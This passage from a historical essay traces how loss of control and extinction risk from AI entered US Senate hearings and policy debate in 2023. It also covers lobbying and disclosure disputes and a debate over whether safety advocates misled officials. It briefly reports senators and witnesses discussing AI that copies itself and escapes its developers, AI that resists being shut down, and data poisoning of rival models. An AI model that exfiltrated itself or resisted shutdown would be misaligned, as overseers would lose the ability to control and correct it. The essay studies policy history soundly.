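| 5. Gather more intelligence on foreign AI developers, and share it | Hardly, though it would help to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement |
| 6. Bring private-sector AI experts into government for short periods | Only indirectly, if some of them raise the subject |
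| 7. Require safety and security measures in the AI that the government buys or develops, along with privacy protections and watermarks | Yes, for those systems |
| 8. Spend more on defence against biological attack | Hardly, though it would help against a pathogen whoever or whatever designed it |

Three of the eight proposals would help, and the international standards might. Tracking hardware is the strongest because it would help officials oversee training, as some supporters of the chip controls had hoped. The purchasing rule is weaker because it would cover only the government's own systems, and a developer would often have finished training a product before an agency bought it.

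The value of the regulatory framework depends on who writes its tests. Matheny wanted officials to base the framework on the risks and benefits to "national security, civil liberties, and competitiveness". Those criteria more obviously cover a model that helps people make a pathogen than one that deceives its testers.

Someone who started from the fear of losing control of AI, rather than from the policies, would first notice that Matheny's list included no research on how to control it. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, later told senators that people needed to be able to make AI systems "want what we want", which would require, at a minimum, a deep understanding of how the systems work. Matheny's list also gave nobody the power to stop a training run. So the 2016 claim holds for several of the measures on his list but fails for those he left out, which matter most to someone with this fear.

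### A closer match in April

Matheny testified again on 19 April, to the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, and his new list came much closer to a policy against loss of control. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Companies would have to report:

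- computing clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips
- training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations
- trained models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

He also wanted the Pentagon to require cloud companies to check customers' identities before letting them train large models. For the longer term, he suggested research on general methods for testing the safety of systems before release, and on controls built into chips that would prevent anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards.

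Matheny presented the reporting rule and the customer checks as ways to keep advanced AI from "bad actors". But a government that receives such reports learns about every very large training run, including one by a well-meaning American company that is about to lose control of its model. This supports the 2016 claim better than anything on the March list does, because an argument from misuse alone had led to rules that Bourgon or Bostrom could have used.

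A group of AI experts and industry figures had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought that stopping while rivals moved ahead was the greater risk. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny replied that an international pause would be close to impossible to verify, and that it was unclear how anyone would use the time. Both objections are fair whichever danger one has in mind. But he later said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity to keep adversaries from stealing their models.

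Someone who mainly feared loss of control would instead have argued that nobody knew how to control the systems the labs were trying to build. The reason for the pause determines when it ends. If the concern is theft, the labs can start again once their security is good enough, whereas solving the control problem requires a scientific result that may take decades.

Matheny also suggested slowing other countries down by attacking their AI, for example through "data poisoning", or corrupting the data a model learns from. This makes sense if the danger is what China might do with a working model, but it looks like a bad idea to someone worried about loss of control, since a powerful model with corrupted training could be even harder to predict. In the same answer he asked for federal research on AI safety, which was not on his March list.

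### What the senators wanted to know

The March hearing began with an argument about whether the psychologist Jordan Peterson could testify by video. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, the acting senior Republican, wanted him to, but Peters insisted that witnesses appear in person. Johnson announced that no Republicans would attend, and he read out parts of Peterson's statement before he left. Peterson warned in it that AI systems would be "much smarter very soon", but his fear was of governments using AI for surveillance.

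The six senators who stayed to ask questions mostly took up harms that were already happening or close at hand:

| Senator | Main subjects in March |
|---|---|
| Gary Peters | Opaque and biased systems, China, biological weapons, face data, government purchasing, general AI |
| Richard Blumenthal | Algorithms that push harmful content to children |
| Maggie Hassan | Cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, intelligence analysis, jobs |
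| Alex Padilla | Diversity among computer scientists, copyright, election disinformation |
| Kyrsten Sinema | Deepfakes, the government's own use of AI, values as an advantage over China |
| Jacky Rosen | The shortage of skilled workers, cyber defence, a national AI strategy |

Senators responded to all three of the dangers Matheny raised, although only Peters asked about biological weapons. None of them asked about tracking hardware, the recommendation that could help most against loss of control.

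Even a plain warning about misuse could be misunderstood. Matheny told Blumenthal that the government should be especially cautious about "open sourcing" large language models, which means releasing them for anyone to download and alter. Blumenthal replied that his own bill aimed at greater transparency and that open sourcing was one way to achieve it.

The April subcommittee was more receptive to regulation than one might expect of a panel on military technology. Its chairman, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, said Congress had acted too late on the internet and asked Matheny what it should do differently this time. Matheny called for a licensing regime for AI models. Manchin then asked the three witnesses to send proposals within 30 to 60 days to help the senators write legislation.

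Rounds, a pilot, ended the April hearing with a description of AI that went beyond misuse. He said an autopilot flies the course a human has set, whereas AI also seemed to decide how to get there and "where it wants to go". He asked the witnesses to criticise this description. Matheny could easily have used the request to explain loss of control to a sympathetic Republican. Instead, he answered that AI systems were still "co-pilots in training" that needed a lot of human supervision, and that they should have to earn a pilot's licence. His answer supported keeping humans in charge but did not mention what might happen if they lost control.

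### The last question in March

In his closing question, Peters asked all three witnesses about artificial general intelligence. He said that warnings about it tended to be "apocalyptic, scary stories", then asked what risks it posed, how likely it realistically was in the near future, and when people might have to confront the harder problems.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, left the forecast to others. She said that such systems would raise many of the existing problems in a "supercharged" form, so the government should deal with those now. Peters replied that he was asking about more powerful systems because the technology was moving too fast for Congress to wait for harm before regulating. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that general AI did not keep him up at night. He worried about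 people going to jail because of a software error, and he expected the harms from stronger systems to be no different.

Matheny, who spoke last, said "I do not know" and called the question really hard. But he said some steps were important whether general AI was nearer or farther than people thought. He named regulation with third-party tests or audits, oversight of where large amounts of computing power go, and more expertise among policymakers.

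Matheny made a version of the 2016 argument but drew a different conclusion. The council had used it to set the fears aside, while Matheny reasoned that Congress should start on the policies that were useful on any timetable.

### Evasion or honest uncertainty

Habryka first raised the exchange in the discussion of Leahy's essay, where someone had proposed that a person lies if they answer a direct question about AI takeover in a way that implies less risk than they privately believe. Habryka offered Matheny's answer as a test of that definition. He was unsure whether to call the answer a lie, though he said it "sure doesn't feel honest", and added that people in the field considered Matheny one of its more open members. Another participant thought calling "I don't know" a lie was a bit of a stretch.

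His later account, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, was shorter and harsher. He said that a senator mentioned apocalyptic risks and asked how likely and how soon they were, and that Matheny "just responded with" the words "I don't know". He thought this answer was intentionally obfuscatory.

The exchange took place, but this version is inaccurate in two ways. Matheny went on to recommend several policies, a detail Habryka had included in his first account. And Peters used "apocalyptic" to describe the stories people told. His question about likelihood was ambiguous, since "that" could have meant either general AI or the apocalypse. Matheny evidently thought he was being asked when general AI would arrive, and "I do not know" was a reasonable answer to that in March 2023. Nobody suspects him of hiding a view on whether AI could help defenders keep up with cyberattacks, yet he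 had used the same words when Hassan asked him about it earlier that morning.

The weakness of this defence is that Peters had also asked what the risks were. Matheny could have said that he did not know when general AI would come, that some serious researchers thought people might be unable to control it, and that the government wasn't prepared. He had also just heard two witnesses say that stronger systems would bring more of the same problems, and listeners couldn't tell from his answer whether he disagreed.

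The transcript supports a charge of omission much better than a charge of deception. Showing that Matheny misled the committee would require knowing what he privately believed about the risk, and Habryka relied on his "best model" of those beliefs without giving evidence for it.

Nobody in the April transcript asked how likely or how soon a catastrophe might be, but Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked each witness what kept him up at night. Matheny said it was AI "being applied to the development of new cyber weapons and bioweapons" for which there were no reliable defences. The simplest explanation is that he meant it, though he may have chosen the fear that best suited a subcommittee on cybersecurity. His answer was consistent with his March testimony. If he was hiding a greater fear, he hid it twice, the second time in reply to a question that let him name anything.

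Peters's closing summary in March covered bias, privacy, China, and new cyber and biological threats, but he didn't return to general AI. He had sponsored a law on human extinction, but at the April hearing he said he was not "like a robot apocalypse guy or anything" before raising how quickly AI could disrupt people's jobs.

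## Spring 2023: extinction risk becomes something officials discuss

On 30 March 2023, about three weeks before Peters told a hearing that he was not a "robot apocalypse guy", people in the White House briefing room laughed at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth. Over the next four months, hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. On 25 July, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee opened a hearing by telling three AI experts that their warnings, including one about human extinction, needed an answer. Safety-motivated people still disagree about whether such warnings changed officials' minds or whether ChatGPT had already mostly done so.

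### The pause letter and the laughter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023, six days after Matheny's first Senate testimony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told senators in written testimony that public discussion had "advanced dramatically" since ChatGPT (Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023).

The Future of Life Institute responded to GPT-4 with an open letter dated 22 March. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which Fortune (2023) described as a way to give society more time to consider the risks. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. They asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but they also asked about propaganda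 and jobs, so a reader could take the letter seriously without thinking about extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In an article for *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and thought governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

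The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted that line to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about his delivery, then said that the government was already working on AI's risks.

Safety-motivated people in Washington had predicted this reaction for years, although some of the laughter may have been at Doocy's deadpan question, which was funny in itself. The laughter did no obvious harm. Five weeks later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four leading AI companies at the White House to discuss the technology's risks. By then, more people had raised the alarm in the press. In April the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI", and at the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, announced that he had left Google to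 speak freely about the dangers.

### How a threat to humanity became a question about jobs

On 16 May, Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee on privacy and technology held the first of several hearings intended to produce rules for AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he began by playing a recording of a computer imitation of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. After the recording, he said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

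When the questions began, Blumenthal quoted a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The sentence clearly refers to extinction, but Blumenthal told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was, and whether he shared the concern about employment.

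Altman could have corrected him in a few words, but instead talked about jobs at some length. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that he was optimistic about the work people would do in future. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the second witness, also talked about jobs.

The third witness, Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising the AI industry's claims, gave his own views on employment and then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and he thought the senators ought to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He said this could happen in many ways and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and the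 questioning passed to Josh Hawley.

On 16 May, a senator read out Altman's own warning about the end of humanity and turned it into a question about employment. Altman's answer mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control, though he signed a statement about extinction two weeks later. His answer is at least as good an example of evasion as Matheny's in March, since he was responding to his own words, while the question Matheny faced was ambiguous. Altman also ran a company that sold the technology, which gave him a commercial reason to be vague that Matheny did not have.

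Blumenthal's part is harder to explain. He seems to have known more about Altman's fears than his question implied. He had talked to Altman in private before the hearing, and near its end he said that the risks from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He may just have chosen to raise the danger that his voters worried about.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, put the danger much more bluntly. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us", and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. This was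 the clearest reference to loss of control of the day. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would like to run the agency and how much he earned.

Altman's written testimony had a similar balance. He gave separate sections to privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. Further on, he mentioned that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions by itself, but he did not explain there why that would be a concern.

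Hawley kept a list of harms during the hearing and read it back to the witnesses: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything. Then he raised the pause letter, which he described as a call to halt all AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, said that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and that about 27,000 people had signed. He said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and had wanted to draw attention to the problem. Altman thought a pause for a set period was the wrong approach and preferred safety standards that a model must meet. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal compared a complete stop to sticking one's head in the sand.

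Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed, but thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks.

### A statement with nothing to argue about

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word statement on 30 May. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the time it appeared, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed too.

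Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that he had kept the statement short because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The pause letter had this problem because anyone who signed it appeared to endorse a six-month halt, and much of the discussion that followed, including Hawley's questions, was about whether a halt was practical. Altman could reject the letter on 16 May and still sign the statement on 30 May, because signing it did not commit him to stopping anything. Hendrycks also wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of people held this fear. Many researchers had expressed it to him privately, and each was more likely to express it publicly if several hundred others did so on the same day.

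The statement was so brief that it left out how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared terrorists with engineered viruses could sign beside someone who feared losing control of the AI itself. It also gave the officials it persuaded no guidance on what to do next. By the end of May, though, advocates at last had a proposal to point to, because Altman and Matheny had both asked senators for a licensing system.

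The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was well chosen for Washington. Five months earlier, Congress had passed a law that included extinction in a list of disasters, and Hendrycks's sentence added AI by name to much the same list.

### What changed by July and December

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. All three witnesses had signed the May statement. The transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is useful to compare with the one from the first hearing.

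| | 16 May | 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| Senators present | 13 | 5 |
| Witnesses | Altman, Montgomery, Marcus | Bengio, Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| The word "extinction" | Nobody said it | Blumenthal said it twice in his opening statement |
| AI that copies itself | Altman, in one answer | Blumenthal, Amodei and Russell |
| Blumenthal's worst fears | Loss of jobs | Extinction and loss of jobs |
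| Hawley's main concerns | Jobs, privacy, manipulation, elections | Workers, children, consumers, national security, and the power of large companies |

Blumenthal's language had changed a great deal. He talked about a system that resists being turned off, and about a superhuman AI that might decide "on its own" to develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water. He wanted a new agency to write rules for companies and fund research on how to stop such systems. He also asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" to shut down a system that gets out of control. Yet he still raised his earlier concern about jobs. "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs," he told the hearing, oddly implying that unemployment was the danger people might overlook.

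Bengio listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among the risks in his first minute. Russell reminded the senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell compared humanity's response to answering an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply. Nobody treated either man as a crank. Russell also asked for a mandatory "kill switch" that would operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

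Amodei's testimony was closer to the older Washington habit, but he was open about his choice of subject. He told the senators that his written statement covered short-term harms, medium-term misuse, and the long-term possibility that autonomous models might threaten humanity. He then said he would concentrate on misuse, because AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Listeners knew he had raised the larger danger and could ask about it, as Blumenthal did. Advocates who had spent years talking only about bioweapons could also have mentioned the larger danger in one extra sentence.

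Congress changed less than the contrast between the two hearings suggests. Blumenthal said that he was responding to the experts' written testimony, so some of the new language came from his choice of witnesses. Far fewer senators attended, and the others had not adopted his vocabulary. Hawley said the "true nightmare" was a few corporations controlling AI.

Word counts also miss some of the discussion. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the spoken record of the May hearing, although one senator quoted a line about the existence of humanity and another described everybody dying. The senators did not pursue the idea then, but by July the chairman was using the technical term and asking follow-up questions.

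In December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". "Alignment" is the safety community's term for the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The title also included "doomsday", a word that people in that community had avoided for years.

Even Hodan Omaar, a critic at the forum, used the field's terms. She worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank that is generally wary of regulation. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she used "existential" in researchers' broad sense rather than the narrower one Congress had adopted in 2022. She separated accidents from misuse and added a category for AI that upsets the balance between states, for example by making one country's nuclear deterrent easier to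 attack.

Omaar objected mainly to the language of "God-like AI". She thought religious metaphors polarise people, and compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a record for machines more intelligent than people like the one physicists could cite for high-energy collisions. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it.

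She still proposed that the senators prepare for the risk, since experts disagreed about it and policymakers could not tell who was right. She suggested an institute that would watch for general AI, as astronomers search for signals from other civilisations, and prepare a plan in case it appears. The Obama administration had wanted something similar from its list of milestones, and now a sceptic at a think tank much like the Niskanen Center was proposing it.

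### Could the warnings have worked sooner?

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka said this happened because people finally ignored the cautious advice. He said the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article, Hogarth's article and the May statement were what had "actually been moving things in the policy space", and guessed that the same could have happened at least a year earlier. As evidence he cited 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, were all drawing attention to the subject after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

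He offered this as one of several stories. In another, which he also found plausible, everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and anyone who had raised extinction before their release "would have been laughed out of the room". OliviaJ leaned towards the second story because she doubted that people could have talked loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared. But she thought the governance people would probably not have made such a statement themselves that spring, and she was glad that the Center for AI Safety had.

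The dates partly support Habryka's view that the warnings mattered. People laughed at Doocy's question four months after ChatGPT appeared and two weeks after GPT-4, so impressive products alone had not made extinction a respectable subject. The most visible change between then and Blumenthal's July speech was who gave the warning, which came from Yudkowsky, whom few officials knew, in March and from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies by July. Blumenthal told his witnesses that many experts besides them had mentioned the threat.

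His claim about timing is weaker, because ChatGPT had changed the minds of some of the people whose warnings counted most. Bengio told the July hearing that the "giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He said that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. Marcus said he had turned from technical writing to policy in February 2023, after Microsoft kept a misbehaving chatbot on the market. Hendrycks could have circulated the same sentence in the spring of 2022, but some of its most valuable signatories probably would not have signed it then.

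Senator Hawley opened his remarks on 16 May by saying that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness. The year he described is almost exactly the one Habryka had in mind. But Hawley meant a hearing on AI of any kind, so he was describing a lack of interest, not the ridicule that people in Washington feared.

The record of 2022 is more favourable to Habryka on ridicule, since Portman and Peters met hardly any over their bill that year. Officials who had listened to a frank advocate then, even if they were politely bored, might have remembered the conversation when ChatGPT appeared a few months later.

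The attention existential risk received in 2015 is weaker evidence than Habryka suggested. It reached Washington, but the 2016 White House report set the subject aside. Altman told Booker that when he and his colleagues founded OpenAI in 2015, even the idea that general AI was possible was "very outside the Overton Window". Still, nobody in Washington tried seven years of steady, open argument on a significant scale, so what it would have achieved is unknown.

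Habryka also thought people stopped being cautious partly because of the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. He thought the scandal had made people fed up with the movement's cautious consensus. Others who discussed the dialogue online disagreed. One thought FTX had essentially nothing to do with it, and that ChatGPT had emboldened people because they could assume that listeners had seen it too. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, too close together for timing to show which explanation is right for the group as a whole. But another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had been moving towards blunt public pessimism since 2021, well before either event, which counts against the FTX theory in his case.

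In the same discussion, one participant said that the people most afraid of AI had been far too pessimistic about governments before ChatGPT, and that he and others had predicted this mistake. By the end of 2023, some evidence supported him. The White House had obtained its voluntary commitments, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and both countries had announced new institutes to work on the problem, all without needing a decade of private efforts to persuade officials first.

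One person who had shared the pessimism saw little use in policy work between about 2018 and 2021, chiefly because they knew of no policies that would help and thought many people were seeking influence without knowing what they would do with it. They now accepted that AI's progress had alarmed more people than they had expected. But they thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been justified, since governments might still do something that made catastrophe more likely. Governments had started talking about the danger sooner than the pessimists expected, but this did not show that they would be good at reducing it. In July, Blumenthal himself complained that the companies' commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable".

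### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

As soon as the pause letter appeared, other researchers objected that it drew attention to the wrong problems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on 31 March that focusing on hypothetical future minds meant ignoring people whom AI companies were already harming. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, and the concentration of power in a few firms. If they were right, safety-motivated people had an unselfish reason not to raise extinction with officials, since doing so would take time away from helping people who needed it now.

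Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as bias, or as beneficial. They asked how worried people were about different dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read.

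This is good evidence that the public doesn't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. It is less informative about officials, whose time is fixed. A senator with seven minutes for questions has to leave something out, and a headline experiment can't measure which bills a committee drops.

The effect the critics feared is hard to see in the two hearings, which give a rough indication of how senators spent their time. In July, right after Russell described Turing's prediction, Blumenthal first asked about the integrity of the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about swindlers who imitate a grandchild's voice, and Marsha Blackburn about musicians' livelihoods. Hawley read from a newspaper report on Kenyan workers who had been paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Gebru and her colleagues had accused the pause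 letter of neglecting this kind of harm, and it came up at the hearing where extinction was most prominent.

In May, a question about jobs displaced a warning about humanity's survival, so if anything the distraction ran the other way. OliviaJ feared more generally that if advocates brought the whole public into the debate, it might become so crowded that nobody dealt with existential risk. Her concern gives safety-motivated people a reason to be selective about publicity, but it hardly favours silence, because other issues can crowd out a danger even more easily when nobody mentions it.

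### Too successful, too soon

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had warned about the rhetoric of an AI race, posted *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage* online in June 2023. He praised the people who had raised awareness of the risk but worried that they might have been too successful too soon. The press was presenting the danger as urgent, and he thought many readers would conclude that it was only a few years away. He accepted that it might be, but guessed it would take longer. If several years passed without a disaster, critics could accuse the whole field of crying wolf, and officials might stop listening just as the danger became real.

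This is a better argument for being careful about dates than for saying nothing about extinction. People who warn of a risk can admit that they do not know when it will arrive, as long as they explain why preparation cannot wait. Bengio did roughly that in July when he told Blumenthal that superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. Amodei took more of a chance when he urged the senators to have restraints on AI in place by 2025 or 2026 because of the biological risks, and warned that otherwise "we're going to have a really bad time".

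## The 2023 dispute over hidden motives and affiliations

By the autumn of 2023 some senators were discussing extinction openly, and reporters had begun to ask who was advising them. Politico published an investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington on 13 October, and a week later the news site Semafor described several new think tanks, most of them linked to effective altruism. That same month Connor Leahy's company, Conjecture, attacked the AI safety community from within. Leahy and the critics quoted by Politico both accused safety-motivated people of hiding something, but the critics thought these people talked about catastrophe far too much and Leahy thought they talked about it far too little.

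### Fellows, grants and an email

Brendan Bordelon's Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find policy posts for a year or two. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

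Outside groups often pay for congressional fellows, and the law allows it. The critics Bordelon quoted objected to Open Philanthropy's funding of fellows because of the group's ties to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's work, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some researchers thought a licensing system would protect those two companies from competitors. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had testified beside Matheny in March, said the influence was "all kind of hidden".

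RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on AI risk and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, which Matheny could spend as he saw fit. On 19 April, the day Matheny asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing regime, his colleague Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another billionaire's policy group. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

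This email looks more like deliberate concealment than anything else in Bordelon's article. RAND's spokesman said Alstott made the request because the document was not final. That may be true, but about 40 staffers is a large audience for an unfinished draft, and Alstott wanted both the text and his name kept off the internet. He was open about his fear of catastrophe by September, when he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

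Matsakis (2023), in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found a similar mixture of frankness and reserve at the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had already met with two dozen lawmakers. Its founder, Daniel Colson, readily said that superintelligence was "the center of our focus". But his first donors were anonymous, and he had recently tried to distance himself from effective altruism, although in 2016 he had co-directed a project to start student groups for the movement at every college. An advocate in 2019 might have done the reverse, publishing his affiliations and keeping quiet about superintelligence.

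### How Horizon and its funder replied

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. He said that even then the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

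Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", which complicates Zwetsloot's answer. It had added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Still, a shared concern about catastrophe had been among the things the programme was looking for, and Horizon's own page no longer mentioned it.

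Zwetsloot also did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said Horizon had always planned to have several funders and refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Yet Good Ventures, another foundation that Moskovitz runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Zwetsloot may well have taken no instructions from the couple, but he depended heavily on their money. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so the 2023 funding was enough for more than four years at that rate.

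There is much less support for the suspicion that this was a scheme to make money for AI companies. Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to charity. In Bordelon's later article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Ted Lieu, the congressman who had signed the extinction statement, said of people in the industry who warn of existential threats, "I believe that they believe what they're saying." He only wondered why they never lobbied him about biased facial recognition.

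Information about the network was also publicly available. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. But to learn who paid for an adviser, a senator had to look up the adviser, then Horizon, then Horizon's donors, and few senators have a reason to do that.

### The charge of lying

Leahy had a different complaint, about a line of reasoning he kept hearing from people who worked on AI safety. He described it in an essay written with a colleague who signs as Gabe. They told him that stopping the race to general AI would be great but was infeasible, so they would argue for something feasible. They said nobody would listen to them on the feasible things if they said anything too extreme, so they would be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies.

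Leahy and Gabe thought that these people were lying anyway. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that progress towards general AI should already have stopped, and that if it continues there is more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.
2. In public they leave this out and put forward something milder, such as support for "responsible scaling policies", under which companies go on building stronger models as long as they meet safety standards that they set themselves.
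3. Listeners predictably conclude that these experts think there is an acceptable way to continue.
4. To hide a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things" is to lie, whatever the intention.
5. So these people are lying, and because they do it to gain influence, they are lying for personal gain.

Commenters mostly argued about step 4. One objected that people ordinarily call this misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that the essay used a loaded word to win the argument in advance. The objection to the word is fair, but a Senate aide who had made a decision based on the false belief would still have reason to complain.

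The same commenter had a better objection, this one to step 3. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and nobody calls this dishonest unless the campaigner conceals the preference for $20 elsewhere. The comparison is limited because voters know that campaigners compromise, and they can guess that a union would prefer a higher wage. In 2023 few officials knew enough about AI safety to guess that an expert who praised a company's safety policy would rather have shut the project down. Leahy and Gabe said people had often told them that their wish to stop was a minority view in the field.

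Step 1 is a claim about what other people privately think, and the only evidence for it was conversations that nobody else could check. Another commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams really held the views attributed to them, and worried that the essay would recast honest disagreement as "secret dishonesty". Someone who puts the danger at 2 percent and favours a moderate policy is being candid. People in Washington apparently tended towards lower estimates than their friends in California, so many of them were probably being candid too.

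The essay also argues that each expert who keeps quiet makes the view look more eccentric, which makes it riskier for the next expert to state it. This argument does not depend on the definition of lying. Leahy and Gabe told anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". The extinction statement in May had addressed the same problem by letting several hundred people speak at once.

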